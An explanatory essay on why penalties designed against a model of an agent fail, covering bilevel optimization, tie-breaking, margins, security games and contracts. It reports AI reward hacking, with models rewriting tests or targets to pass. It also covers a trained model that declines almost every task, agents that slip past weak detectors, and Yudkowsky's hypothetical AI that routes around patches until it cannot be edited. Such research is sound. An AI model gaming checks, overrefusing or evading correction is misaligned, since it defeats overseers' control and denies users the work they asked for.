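# Why penalties tuned to one model of an agent fail against stronger or differently rational agents

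## How a penalty is computed against a model of the agent

A penalty is a loss that one party, the designer, attaches to behaviour it wants to discourage in another, the agent. The designer and agent may be a company and the AI system it trains, a hospital and an employee it audits, or a police force planning patrols and a would-be attacker.

Honest work gets punished when detectors misfire, and staff who fear punishment get less done. A designer therefore looks for the penalty that deters the unwanted behaviour with the least harm, which requires predicting what the agent will do under each possible penalty. The prediction relies on an agent model, which is a set of assumptions about which actions the agent can take, how far ahead it plans and how it chooses. If the real agent differs from the model, the penalty can fail even when the designer's arithmetic is correct.

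The economist Gary Becker gave this kind of calculation its modern form in 1968, when he treated the decision to commit a crime as a comparison between the gain from the offence and the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to AI systems in training. In the paper's narrow sense, a reward gives a system an incentive to do something if training on that reward makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the system reasons about rewards.

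### Proxy reward and true reward

A penalty is usually needed because what the agent is rewarded for (the proxy reward) differs from what the designer wants (the true reward). *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small programming environment where both can be computed exactly. A language model is given some numbers and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each one once to reach a target. It can edit two files, one containing the problem and its solution and the other containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A model that rewrites the test to always pass can get the proxy reward without earning the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

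Khalifa and colleagues then tried a flat penalty p on cheating. An honest solution received a reward of 1, a cheat received 1 − p and a failure received 0. They tested p at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a model that, without a penalty, was cheating on about 96% of attempts by the end of training. The penalties brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model's rate of real solutions kept improving.

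Simple arithmetic suggests why the size of the penalty p should matter. Suppose the model solves a puzzle with probability s when it tries honestly. Honest effort earns an average reward of s and cheating earns 1 − p, so honest effort earns more only if p exceeds 1 − s. A penalty of 0.25 is enough only for a model that solves more than three quarters of the puzzles. The best solving rate under any of the training conditions was about 0.78, just above that threshold. A weaker solver needs a larger penalty, so the designer cannot set p without knowing something about the agent.

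### The two-level problem

Choosing a penalty is an optimization problem with another optimization problem inside it. In the inner problem, the agent takes the penalty as given and finds the action with the highest payoff. In the outer problem, the designer finds the penalty for which the agent's solution leaves the designer best off. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2023), in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization*, trace it to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's work of 1934. Economists still use the term "Stackelberg game" for a game in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding.

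In symbols, let A be the list of actions the agent can take, R(a) the proxy reward for action a, and q(a) the probability that the detector fires when the agent takes it. Each firing costs the agent p. The agent picks

a*(p) = the action a in A that maximizes R(a) − q(a)·p

and the designer, whose payoff is D, picks

p ≥ 0 to maximize D(a*(p), p).

The action a*(p) is the agent's best response to p. If two actions tie, the usual convention is that the agent takes the one the designer prefers. The penalty affects D directly, through the loss it causes the designer, and indirectly, through its effect on the agent. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) has the same structure for employment contracts, where the terms affect the employer directly and also through the effort the employee chooses.

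### A worked example

Suppose an agent can do the work honestly, take a shortcut (shortcut A) or do nothing. A detector fires on 90% of shortcuts and, by mistake, on 10% of honest work. False alarms also hurt the designer, so honest work is worth 10 − 0.1p to the designer, where p is the penalty.

| Action | Proxy reward R(a) | Chance the detector fires q(a) | Agent's expected payoff | Designer's payoff |
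|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 10% | 10 − 0.1p | 10 − 0.1p |
| Shortcut A | 14 | 90% | 14 − 0.9p | −20 |
| Nothing | 9 | 0% | 9 | 0 |

Without a penalty the agent takes the shortcut, which yields 14, while honest work yields 10. Honest work is at least as good as the shortcut when 10 − 0.1p ≥ 14 − 0.9p, or p ≥ 5. It is at least as good as doing nothing when 10 − 0.1p ≥ 9, or p ≤ 10. So honest work is a best response only for penalties between 5 and 10. Below 5 the agent takes the shortcut and the designer loses 20. Above 10 the false alarms make honest work worse than doing nothing, so the agent does nothing and the designer gets 0. Within the range the designer's payoff falls from 9.5 at p = 5 to 9 at p = 10, so the computed optimum is p = 5.

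In general, the lower limit is the extra reward from the shortcut divided by the difference in detection rates, so here it is 4 / 0.8 = 5. The detector's accuracy therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the detector fired on only half of shortcuts, the lower limit would be 4 / 0.4 = 10, and only one workable penalty would remain. Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar condition for a model that answers questions and may be audited. Honest answers earn the model more reward when the probability of an audit, multiplied by the gap between the reward for a good answer and the punishment for a bad one, exceeds what the model gains from a bad answer.

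Training has a similar upper limit. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a coding model on its own and gave it a positive reward for declining to answer, it ended up declining almost everything.

The same procedure works for larger problems. For each of the agent's actions, the designer finds the best penalty that makes that action a best response, then keeps the best of the results. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies this procedure to a hospital that audits how employees access patient records. The hospital chooses which accesses to inspect and how large a fine x to impose for a violation it finds. Its own payoff also falls in proportion to x, whether or not it catches anyone, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace. The employee's payoff depends on the product of the inspection probability and the fine, which makes each separate problem hard to solve exactly,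 but the paper shows that a computer can get as close to the optimum as the designer likes in reasonable time.

### What the model of the agent contains

The calculation above relied on an action set, a planning horizon and a decision rule.

The action set A has three entries in the example, and the two inequalities compare honest work only with the other two. Real agents often have more ways to misbehave than a designer would think to list. In the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, one model overrode the test, while a smaller one changed the target to a number it could reach.

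The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent counts the consequences of its actions. The agent in the example chooses once, so its horizon is a single step. For longer tasks, researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) models agents this way and lets a designer pay them extra, at a cost to the designer, for the actions it wants. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 represents the horizon by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value when γ = 0.9 and about 90% when γ = 0.99. The agent's best response is a whole plan of actions, and the best plan can change with γ.

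The decision rule turns payoffs into a choice. Best response is the common rule, but the survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) also describes rules for attackers who are not fully rational. In one, the probability that the attacker picks a target is proportional to e^(wc + b), where c is the chance that guards are at the target, b is how attractive the target is, and w is a negative number. More guards make an attack on that target less likely but never rule it out. Trained language models also choose with some randomness. The worst-affected model in the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues cheated on 96.3% of attempts when it always produced its most probable next token, and on 85.0% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

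A designer who writes the agent's reward function knows R(a), at least on paper, but has to estimate it when the agent is a person. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists a misjudged reward among the problems that can make a design fail, along with ties and agents that do not best-respond.

### Where these problems arise

In reinforcement learning, the agent is a policy, a rule for picking actions, which a learning algorithm adjusts to earn more reward. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) defines the designer's problem as finding the reward function whose trained policy scores best on the task itself, with the learning algorithm held fixed. The candidate reward functions are short programs. For a robot that has to cross a crowd, *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for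 a collision and a term for the remaining distance, and has a language model propose variations. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) tunes the discount factor along with the reward function, and shows that the resulting reward can make up for biases in a particular learning algorithm. The reward may therefore suit that algorithm better than any other.

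Security agencies face the problem when they have fewer guards than places to guard. The designer controls the probability of a guard at each target, and raising it affects the attacker much as a higher penalty would. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two patrols. The attacker gains 1, 2, 4 and 10 from striking the four targets, in order, when they are unguarded, and loses 1, 4, 4 and 5 when they are guarded. The best schedule guards them with probabilities of about 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66, which reduces the attacker's expected gain from each to zero. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes systems of this type that planned police patrols at Los Angeles airport from 2007 and assigned air marshals to US flights from 2009.

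Employment contracts are the oldest case. The employer sees results but not effort, so can pay only for results. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) work through an agent who can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1 or make a high effort at a cost of 2. The outcomes are worth 0, 1 or 7 to the employer. Moderate effort produces the top outcome half the time, and high effort does so five times in six. A contract that pays 1 for the middle outcome and 3 for the top one induces moderate effort and leaves the employer with 2 on average. Paying 3 for the top outcome alone induces high effort and leaves the employer with 3.5. The method again solves a separate problem for each action. Dütting and colleagues warn that the optimal contract requires exact knowledge of costs and probabilities and is sensitive to small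 changes in them.

### Why designers rely on a model

Designers often cannot try several penalties on the real agent and keep the one that works, because the agent is not available. Perrault and colleagues report that airport planners, who cannot run trials on terrorists, took the attacker's payoffs from safety experts. Attacks are so rare that the result was hard to check. Testing is easier where offences are common. In Los Angeles, researchers compared their subway patrols against fare evasion with the existing ones over 21 days, and theirs caught significantly more evaders.

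In reinforcement learning, the main obstacle is training time. Li and colleagues estimate that evaluating one reward function takes hours of training and that a full search takes hundreds of hours. Zhao and colleagues reduce this time by testing candidates on stand-ins. They first check whether a reward ranks recorded robot trajectories in the same order as a few simple rules do, which takes minutes. They then train small policies on the rewards that pass, and only then train the full policy. Most candidates are therefore kept or rejected based on a simpler agent than the one that will eventually use the reward.

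An agent in training changes while the designer is measuring it. If the designer makes a cheating detector's score part of the training signal, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *HACKTRACE*, the agent also changes in response to the penalty itself. Agarwal and colleagues allow for these changes without modeling them. Their controller picks one of eight reward tables, trains the coding model and its auditor for a while, measures the result and picks again. The share of attempts that produced wrong code fell from 0.619 to 0.286, while under two fixed tables it stayed near 0.6. Each figure comes from a single training run. Adjusting the rewards during training also fitted them to the training problems. On a different set of programming problems, the adaptively trained model still made the fewest errors, but it declined so many tasks that it scored below the untrained model on the designer's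 own measure.

So most designers compute the penalty against a model, which can be wrong in two directions. The real agent may be more capable than the model assumes: it may have actions the model omits, plan over more steps or learn better. Or it may be less rational and sometimes choose an action with a lower payoff. In the example, a more capable agent may find something with a payoff above 9.5 when p = 5. A less rational one may occasionally take the shortcut even at p = 8, where its payoff is 6.8, compared with 9.2 for honest work, and the designer loses 20 each time.

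## Why the cheapest effective penalty leaves the agent indifferent

At the computed optimum of p = 5, the agent gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 from honest work and 14 − 4.5 = 9.5 from shortcut A, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it works honestly, the designer gets 9.5, and if it takes the shortcut, the designer loses 20. The calculation gives the designer 9.5 only because it assumes that an indifferent agent does what the designer prefers.

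### Why the optimum falls on a tie

The tie does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a penalty makes the agent's payoff from honest work strictly higher than its payoff from the shortcut. These payoffs change smoothly with p, so the designer can lower p slightly and the agent will still work honestly. Each unit of penalty reduces the designer's payoff by 0.1 through false alarms, so the lower penalty is better for the designer and the original one was not optimal. The best penalty that deters the shortcut must therefore give the two actions equal payoffs. In optimization terms, the constraint that honest work must have at least as high a payoff as the shortcut "binds" at the optimum, meaning that it holds with equality.

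The argument works only if penalties have drawbacks. If the detector never flagged honest work and penalties had no other drawback, any penalty above about 4.44 would deter the shortcut equally well, and the designer could choose 50 to be safe.

The cheapest effective payment also leaves the agent indifferent, because the designer has to fund it. In the employment example from Dütting and colleagues, the employer does best by paying 3 for the top outcome alone. High effort then earns the agent 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5, and moderate effort earns 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. The employer's computed profit of 3.5 depends on the agent choosing high effort, and would fall to 2.5 with moderate effort.

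Scarce guards also lead to ties. The patrol schedule in the first section reduced the attacker's expected gain to zero at all four targets, a four-way tie. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) explains that such ties keep arising because a guard at a target the attacker already avoids is more useful elsewhere, so good algorithms spread guards until several targets are equally attractive.

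When the designer sets more than one number, the settings that leave the agent indifferent form a boundary. *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (2026) has an example with two parallel roads, which cost a driver 1.0 and 1.2 before tolls. The driver takes the road with the lower total cost, and is indifferent whenever the first toll is 0.2 higher than the second. At any such pair of tolls, every split of traffic between the roads is a best response.

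### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

A designer can assume that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor or against it. The optimistic value of a penalty is the designer's highest payoff among the agent's best responses to it, and the pessimistic value is the lowest. An optimistic solution is a penalty with the highest optimistic value, and a pessimistic solution is one with the highest pessimistic value. Game theorists call these strong and weak Stackelberg solutions. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the optimistic agent as collaborative and the pessimistic one as adversarial, though both consider the designer's payoff only to break ties.

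In the worked example, the optimistic and pessimistic values differ only at the penalties p = 5 and p = 10. At p = 5 they are 9.5 and −20. At p = 10, where honest work ties with doing nothing, they are 9 and 0. Between 5 and 10 there is no tie, and both values equal 10 − 0.1p.

The optimistic solution is p = 5, but the pessimistic problem has no solution. A penalty of 5.1 gives the designer 9.49, 5.01 gives 9.499 and 5.001 gives 9.4999. For any penalty above 5, a smaller one that is still above 5 does better, but at 5 itself the pessimistic value drops to −20. The designer can therefore get as close to 9.5 as it likes but never reach it.

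*Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) notes that pessimistic problems can lack a solution even when every payoff is continuous and the set of choices is closed and bounded, conditions that guarantee a solution in ordinary optimization. The worst-case payoff can jump at a tie, as it does at p = 5. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), pessimistic problems are also harder to compute, because finding the agent's worst reply effectively adds a third level to the problem. Guo and colleagues report that research on security games adopted the optimistic version mainly because the pessimistic one can lack a solution. Designers therefore assume a cooperative agent largely for mathematical convenience, even when the agent is a would-be attacker.

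### Breaking the tie with a small change

The usual defence of the optimistic assumption is that the designer can break the tie with little loss. At p = 5.01, the agent gets 9.499 from honest work and 9.491 from the shortcut, so it strictly prefers honest work. The designer gets 9.499 instead of 9.5.

The theory behind this comes from *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), which studies Stackelberg games in which the leader may commit to a random strategy. The payoffs that the leader can expect under different ways of breaking ties form an interval. In "generic" games, roughly those without special coincidences in the payoffs, this interval shrinks to a single number. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) explains that this result means the leader in most games has another commitment that is almost as good and does not depend on how the follower breaks ties. It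 does not mean that followers break ties in the leader's favour.

A small game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) has the same structure. The leader chooses the probability x of making its first move. Below x = 1/2 the follower's reply gives the leader 3 + x, and above 1/2 the follower switches and the leader gets 1 + x. The leader therefore wants x as close to 1/2 as possible without going over. At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in its favor and 1.5 if not, while x = 0.49 gives the leader 3.49 for certain.

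Raising the penalty slightly deters a perfectly rational agent that would otherwise be indifferent, but it does little to protect a designer whose numbers are slightly wrong. At p = 5.01, the agent loses only 0.008 by taking the shortcut. If the detector catches 89% of shortcuts instead of the assumed 90%, the shortcut's payoff rises to 9.54, so the agent takes it and the designer loses 20.

### When a small change cannot help

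Sometimes the designer cannot make even the small change that would break the tie. Wu and colleagues study rewards that a designer adds to a Markov decision process, and they give an example on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or to a goal worth 2. The designer may add a reward of up to 1 at a cell on the way to the goal worth 2, and gets a payoff of 1 if the agent passes through that cell. If the designer adds less than 1, the agent walks to the goal worth 3. If it adds exactly 1, both routes give the agent 3. The optimistic value of the game is therefore 1, while the pessimistic value is 0 whatever the designer does. Breaking the tie would take a reward slightly above 1, which is over the limit. A legal limit of 5 on the penalty in the worked example would put the designer in the same position.

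The designer's options can also be too coarse to break a tie in the designer's favour. A security agency that wants the attacker to choose a particular target can normally guard that target slightly less and the others slightly more. But air marshals fly whole sequences of connected flights, and a patrol boat covers every target on its route, so the agency cannot always adjust one target alone. Guo and colleagues construct a case with four targets, one patrol and four possible routes. The optimistic solution uses three of the routes a third of the time each, and gives the defender −1/3 if the attacker strikes target 2. No nearby schedule makes target 2 the attacker's strict favourite. Using the first route a little less makes the attacker prefer target 1, and any other small shift makes it prefer target 3 or 4. Small changes can therefore secure the defender only close to −2/3, whereas an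 entirely different schedule, which splits the time about equally between the first and fourth routes, secures close to −1/2.

The optimistic solution can therefore overstate what the defender will get, and adjusting it slightly may not lead to the best schedule. Guo and colleagues tested ten sets of randomly generated games with three or more patrols. In 18% to 38% of cases, the optimistic solution's predicted payoff was higher than any small change to the schedule could guarantee. In 4% to 14% of cases, a different schedule had a better guarantee. Their method identifies the targets that the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer and optimizes over only those. It took almost no more computing time than the optimistic method. The problem essentially disappears when patrols can skip any target on their route.

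In some problems no reward produces a unique best response. Wu and colleagues remove an obstacle from their grid, which gives each of the two routes a twin that passes through the same rewarded cells and ends at the same goal. The agent therefore earns the same reward from a route and its twin, whatever reward the designer adds. This tie is harmless because the designer is equally happy with either one. The designer needs every best response to be good, but there can be more than one.

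### Moving the reward away from the boundary

Wu and colleagues build their remedy on this by finding the region of rewards under which each of the agent's possible plans is a best response. In the worked example, the region for honest work is the range of penalties from 5 to 10. Ties between good and bad plans lie on the edges of the region, so the designer should choose a reward in the interior of the wanted plan's region, where a small change in any direction leaves that plan optimal.

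Their proof that this works is by contradiction. In their main model, the designer's payoff counts the agent's visits to the states where the designer has placed rewards. Suppose a reward lies in the interior of the region where the wanted plan is a best response, but the agent is indifferent between that plan and one that is worse for the designer. The worse plan must visit the rewarded states less often. If every added reward falls by the same tiny amount, the wanted plan therefore loses more, and the agent switches to the worse plan. But in the interior, a tiny change cannot stop the wanted plan from being a best response, so the agent cannot be indifferent.

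A reward of this type can achieve the full optimistic payoff exactly when the designer can reach that payoff with some budget left over. In the first grid example, any reward between 1 and the budget works if the budget is above 1, but no such reward exists if the budget is exactly 1. Wu and colleagues also prove a converse: if some optimal reward is immune to ties, an optimal reward exists in the interior. Designers who cannot find one must give up some of the optimistic payoff or accept the risk from ties.

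The method also guards against the agent misperceiving the added rewards. The slack of a reward, which Wu and colleagues call the margin, is the total amount by which the added rewards can change before the wanted plan stops being a best response. If the agent misperceives the added rewards by less than the slack in total, the designer still gets its full payoff.

The other error is imperfect rationality. An agent may choose worse plans some of the time, with a randomness that a number τ measures. At τ = 0 the agent is fully rational, and larger values make it more random. If the reward lies in the interior, then

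designer's payoff ≥ (1 − 2τ·ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))) × promised payoff

where |A| is the number of actions in each state, γ is the discount factor and b is the margin, meaning how much worse for the agent its best alternative plan is. Suppose there are four actions, γ = 0.9, b = 0.1 and τ = 0.001. The formula then guarantees about 72% of the promised payoff. Halving the margin to 0.05 reduces the guarantee to about 45%. At γ = 0.99 with the original margin the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore most useful for agents with short horizons and designs with large margins.

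The guarantee against ties may fail, even with an interior reward, if the designer cares about something other than visits to the rewarded states. In another grid example, the designer can place a reward only at the end of two equally good routes, but wants the agent to pass through a cell that lies on only one of them. Every positive reward is in the interior, yet the agent remains indifferent between the routes. Wu and colleagues extend their method to such cases by requiring that the agent's whole reward function, not only the added part, has room to move in every direction. They leave open when a designer can achieve this.

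### How much the margin matters in experiments

Wu and colleagues compared their method with the standard one in three simulated problems. In each, a defender places decoys to lure an attacker away from the real targets, and divides a budget of 4 among the decoys to make them attractive. The defender's payoff depends on how likely the attacker is to end up at a decoy. Two of the problems are grid worlds, where the attacker moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. The third is an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through a computer network.

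For each design, the researchers considered all plans that give the attacker close to its best payoff and computed the defender's payoff under the one worst for the defender. "Error" in the table is how far the attacker's payoff may fall below its best.

| Problem | Promised payoff | Standard design, error 0.001 | Interior design, error 0.001 | Standard design, error 0.000001 | Interior design, error 0.000001 |
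|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.379 | 0.396 | 0.432 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.495 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.247 | 0.654 | 0.248 | 0.655 |

The two designs for the 6 × 6 grid are similar. The standard method puts 1.946 and 1.774 on the two decoys, and the interior method puts 2.122 and 1.869. Both are predicted to yield 0.433, but when the attacker may fall 0.001 short of its best payoff, the standard design guarantees only a quarter of that. Even when the allowed shortfall is one ten-billionth, its guarantee is more than 0.03 below 0.433, which indicates a real tie in the attacker's payoffs rather than a small margin. The standard design also earned less than the interior design against attackers that err at random.

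In the attack graph, the standard design puts 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other. The interior design spends the whole budget, splitting it 2.667 and 1.333 between the two decoys. In this model the defender gains nothing by leaving budget unspent, so it loses nothing by choosing the safer design. The standard method neither looked for ties nor avoided them. It stopped at the first design it could prove optimal, and in the 10 × 10 grid that design happened to be nearly as safe as the interior one.

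The extra computation was modest for problems of this size. The search for the largest slack took 10 to 20 steps, each lasting between a fraction of a second and about six minutes on a laptop.

### The largest margin in the worked example

In the worked example a safer penalty does cost the designer something. The margin at a penalty p is the smaller of two gaps. Honest work beats the shortcut by 0.8p − 4, which grows with p, and beats doing nothing by 1 − 0.1p, which shrinks. The smaller gap is largest where the two are equal:

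0.8p − 4 = 1 − 0.1p, so p = 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.56.

There the margin is 0.44 and the designer's payoff is 9.44.

| Penalty p | Honest work pays the agent | Shortcut A pays the agent | Margin | Designer's payoff from honest work | Lowest detection rate that still deters shortcut A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 5.01 | 9.499 | 9.491 | 0.008 | 9.499 | 89.8% |
| 5.56 | 9.44 | 9.00 | 0.44 | 9.44 | 82% |
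| 7.5 | 9.25 | 7.25 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 63% |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 50% |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 5.56 lowers the designer's payoff by about 0.06, or 0.6%. A shortcut lowers it by 29.5 compared with honest work. The higher penalty is therefore better if an indifferent agent would take the shortcut more than about once in 530 attempts, provided that the agent works honestly every time at 5.56. Any agent that always takes an action within 0.44 of its best payoff will work honestly at that penalty. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) call such actions δ-best responses, where δ is the permitted shortfall, and design contracts for the one that is worst for the designer.

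The penalty with the largest margin is safest when the agent misjudges its payoffs. When the agent misjudges the size of the penalty, the safest is 7.5, the middle of the range, because the perceived penalty can be off by 2.5 in either direction. The margin at 7.5 is only 0.25, since false alarms make doing nothing almost as attractive as honest work. The shortcut is also worse for the designer than doing nothing, leaving it with −20 instead of 0, so a designer may reasonably accept a smaller margin over doing nothing to get a larger one over the shortcut.

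### When rounding errors create a tie

A design can fail when solved by computer even if the agent's best response is unique on paper. In *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2022) construct a problem that passes every ordinary check of good behaviour. The agent has one best response to each of the designer's choices, and the whole problem has one solution. But software satisfies curved constraints only to within a small tolerance, and in this problem even an arbitrarily small tolerance changes the answer completely.

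The designer chooses two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each from a fixed range. The agent chooses several numbers, and two of them, u and v, affect the designer, whose payoff is x₁ − 2u + v. The agent's payoff includes the term −z·(x₁ + x₂ − u − v), where z is another of its numbers. Choosing u = x₁ and v = x₂ makes the bracket zero, its lowest possible value, so the agent prefers this choice whenever z is above zero. A chain of constraints, each requiring one number to be at least the square of the one before, keeps z above zero, but with a chain of six numbers z can be as small as about 0.0000000002.

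That tiny number is the agent's entire incentive to choose u and v as the designer expects. Software with a tolerance of one hundred-millionth treats z = 0 as allowed. Then u and v have no effect on the agent's payoff, so the agent has a whole range of equally good choices instead of a unique best response.

Suppose both of the designer's numbers can lie between 1 and 10. The true solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, which gives the designer 9. With the tolerance, an optimistic calculation gives x₁ = x₂ = 10 and a predicted payoff of 20, while a pessimistic one gives x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a predicted payoff of −2. If the designer uses the optimistic answer against the real agent, the designer gets 0. Wider ranges can make the errors arbitrarily large, and a stricter tolerance does not help for long, because a slightly longer chain brings the errors back. With six numbers in the chain, the inner level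 has only 8 variables and 16 constraints, and all the constraint coefficients are 1.

Beck and colleagues constructed their problem to fail, so it doesn't show how often practical designs fail. They trace the failure to the curved constraints and prove that problems with only linear payoffs and constraints behave better. In these linear problems, under mild conditions, a nearly correct answer is close to a designer's choice paired with a best response to it, and the error in the designer's payoff is proportional to the tolerance. But the agent may have other best responses to that choice, so the result does not protect the designer from an agent that breaks the tie differently. The worked example has this problem even though its payoffs are linear in p. If a program returns a penalty of 4.9999 instead of 5, the error is only 0.0001, but the agent's best response is the shortcut.

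## Actions the model left out

A margin protects the designer from an agent that misjudges its payoffs slightly, but not from an action missing from the calculation, because nothing limits how much such an action benefits the agent or harms the designer.

### What a longer list of actions does

Let A be the designer's list of the agent's actions and A′ the full list of what the agent can do, which contains A and at least one other action. Under any penalty, the agent's best payoff over A′ is at least as high as its best payoff over A, because every action in A is still available. But the designer's payoff depends on which action the agent picks, and an action missing from A could lower that payoff by any amount without affecting the designer's calculation, which covers only A.

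Many extra actions make no difference, and some help, as when an agent finds a better way to do honest work. In the worked example at p = 5, honest work gives the agent 9.5 after penalties, so an unmodelled action matters only if it gives at least that much. An action the detector never flags can beat honest work with a proxy reward just above 9.5, even though honest work has a proxy reward of 10.

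Suppose the agent finds a second shortcut, B, that has the same proxy reward as shortcut A, 14, and does the designer the same harm, but the detector fires on it only 20% of the time. At p = 5, the agent's expected reward is 14 − 1 = 13 for shortcut B and 9.5 for honest work, so it takes B. The designer expected 9.5 and instead loses 20. The penalty with the largest margin, 5.56, would not have helped, because honest work would still yield 3.44 less than shortcut B.

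| Penalty p | Honest work | Shortcut A | Shortcut B | Nothing | Agent's best response | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 9 | Either shortcut | −20 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 13 | 9 | Shortcut B | −20 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 9 | Shortcut B | −20 |
| 25 | 7.5 | −8.5 | 9 | 9 | Shortcut B or nothing | −20 or 0 |
| 40 | 6 | −22 | 6 | 9 | Nothing | 0 |

Deterring shortcut B takes a penalty of at least 25, but at that level false alarms have already made honest work worse for the agent than doing nothing. Honest work only catches up with shortcut B at p = 40, where each is worth 6 to the agent and doing nothing is worth 9. So no penalty makes honest work a best response. A designer who discovers shortcut B and keeps raising the penalty goes from losing 20 to getting nothing, and the work is never done.

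Each unwanted action has its own lower limit on the penalty. The formula that gave 5 for shortcut A gives 4 / 0.1 = 40 for shortcut B, because the detector fires on B only 10 percentage points more often than on honest work. The penalty has to meet the highest limit in A′, but the designer has computed only the highest limit in A. False alarms cap the useful penalty at 10, so no penalty works if any unwanted action has a limit above 10. The detector must therefore fire on each unwanted action with a probability of at least 0.1 plus a tenth of the action's extra reward. If the extra reward is above 9, even a detector that never misses is too weak.

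If the detector flags an action less often than honest work, a higher penalty makes that action more attractive relative to honest work. An action with a proxy reward of 14 that the detector never flags scores 4 more than honest work when there is no penalty and 5 more when p = 10. A higher penalty cannot make up for a detector that misses the action, but better detection can help, and so can fewer false alarms, because they allow a larger penalty. If the detector flagged only 1% of honest work, any penalty between about 21 and 100 would deter shortcut B, even with the 20% detection rate. But the designer would have to know about shortcut B to choose a penalty that high. A designer who had listed only shortcut A would compute a penalty of about 4.5.

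A penalty can also move the agent from a bad action to a worse one. Suppose shortcut B has a proxy reward of 13.9 and causes the designer a loss of 100. Without a penalty, the agent takes shortcut A and the designer loses 20. At p = 5, the reward after the penalty is 9.5 for A and 12.9 for B, so the agent takes B and the designer loses 100.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose an optimizer finds that X is the best option, and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X. The next-best option may be a very similar X′ that the penalty does not cover.

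His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers researching a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin willingly. After one more patch, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and its behavior seems fine. It keeps getting more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

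In each round, the programmers see the best action under the current goal, subtract a penalty that rules it out, and check the new best action. The check covers only the actions the AI can think of at the time, which are the set A in the notation above. Each patch is correct for A, but A grows as the AI becomes more capable, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence of how a more capable version would behave.

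The formal argument implies that the agent will move to the highest-scoring action left, which need not resemble the old one. Yudkowsky expects the two to be similar because similar actions tend to lead to the goal for the same reason. Shortcut B earns 14 because the detector distinguishes it from shortcut A but the proxy reward does not.

He expects the problem only when three conditions hold. First, the system selects actions by their results, so whatever made it choose X would also favor similar actions. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all those similar actions. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer could forbid the center square and check that none of the other eight serves the same purpose. Third, the designer lacks an exact test of what they want. Chess has too many positions to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to patch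 its moves one at a time.

Most AI training lacks such a test. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe every reward signal as a compressed version of what people want. Compression gives different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn equal reward. Any group of behaviours with equal scores may include some that nobody has thought of. They also sort reward hacking by what the model exploits, from surface features such as the length of an answer to the environment itself, as when a model rewrites its tests. They conclude that ad hoc patches are not enough.

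Yudkowsky supports the argument mainly by analogy with people. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a similar one that barely complies. A reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the same problem, gives an early software example, AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Changes to the game's rules served as patches, and several times the program found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

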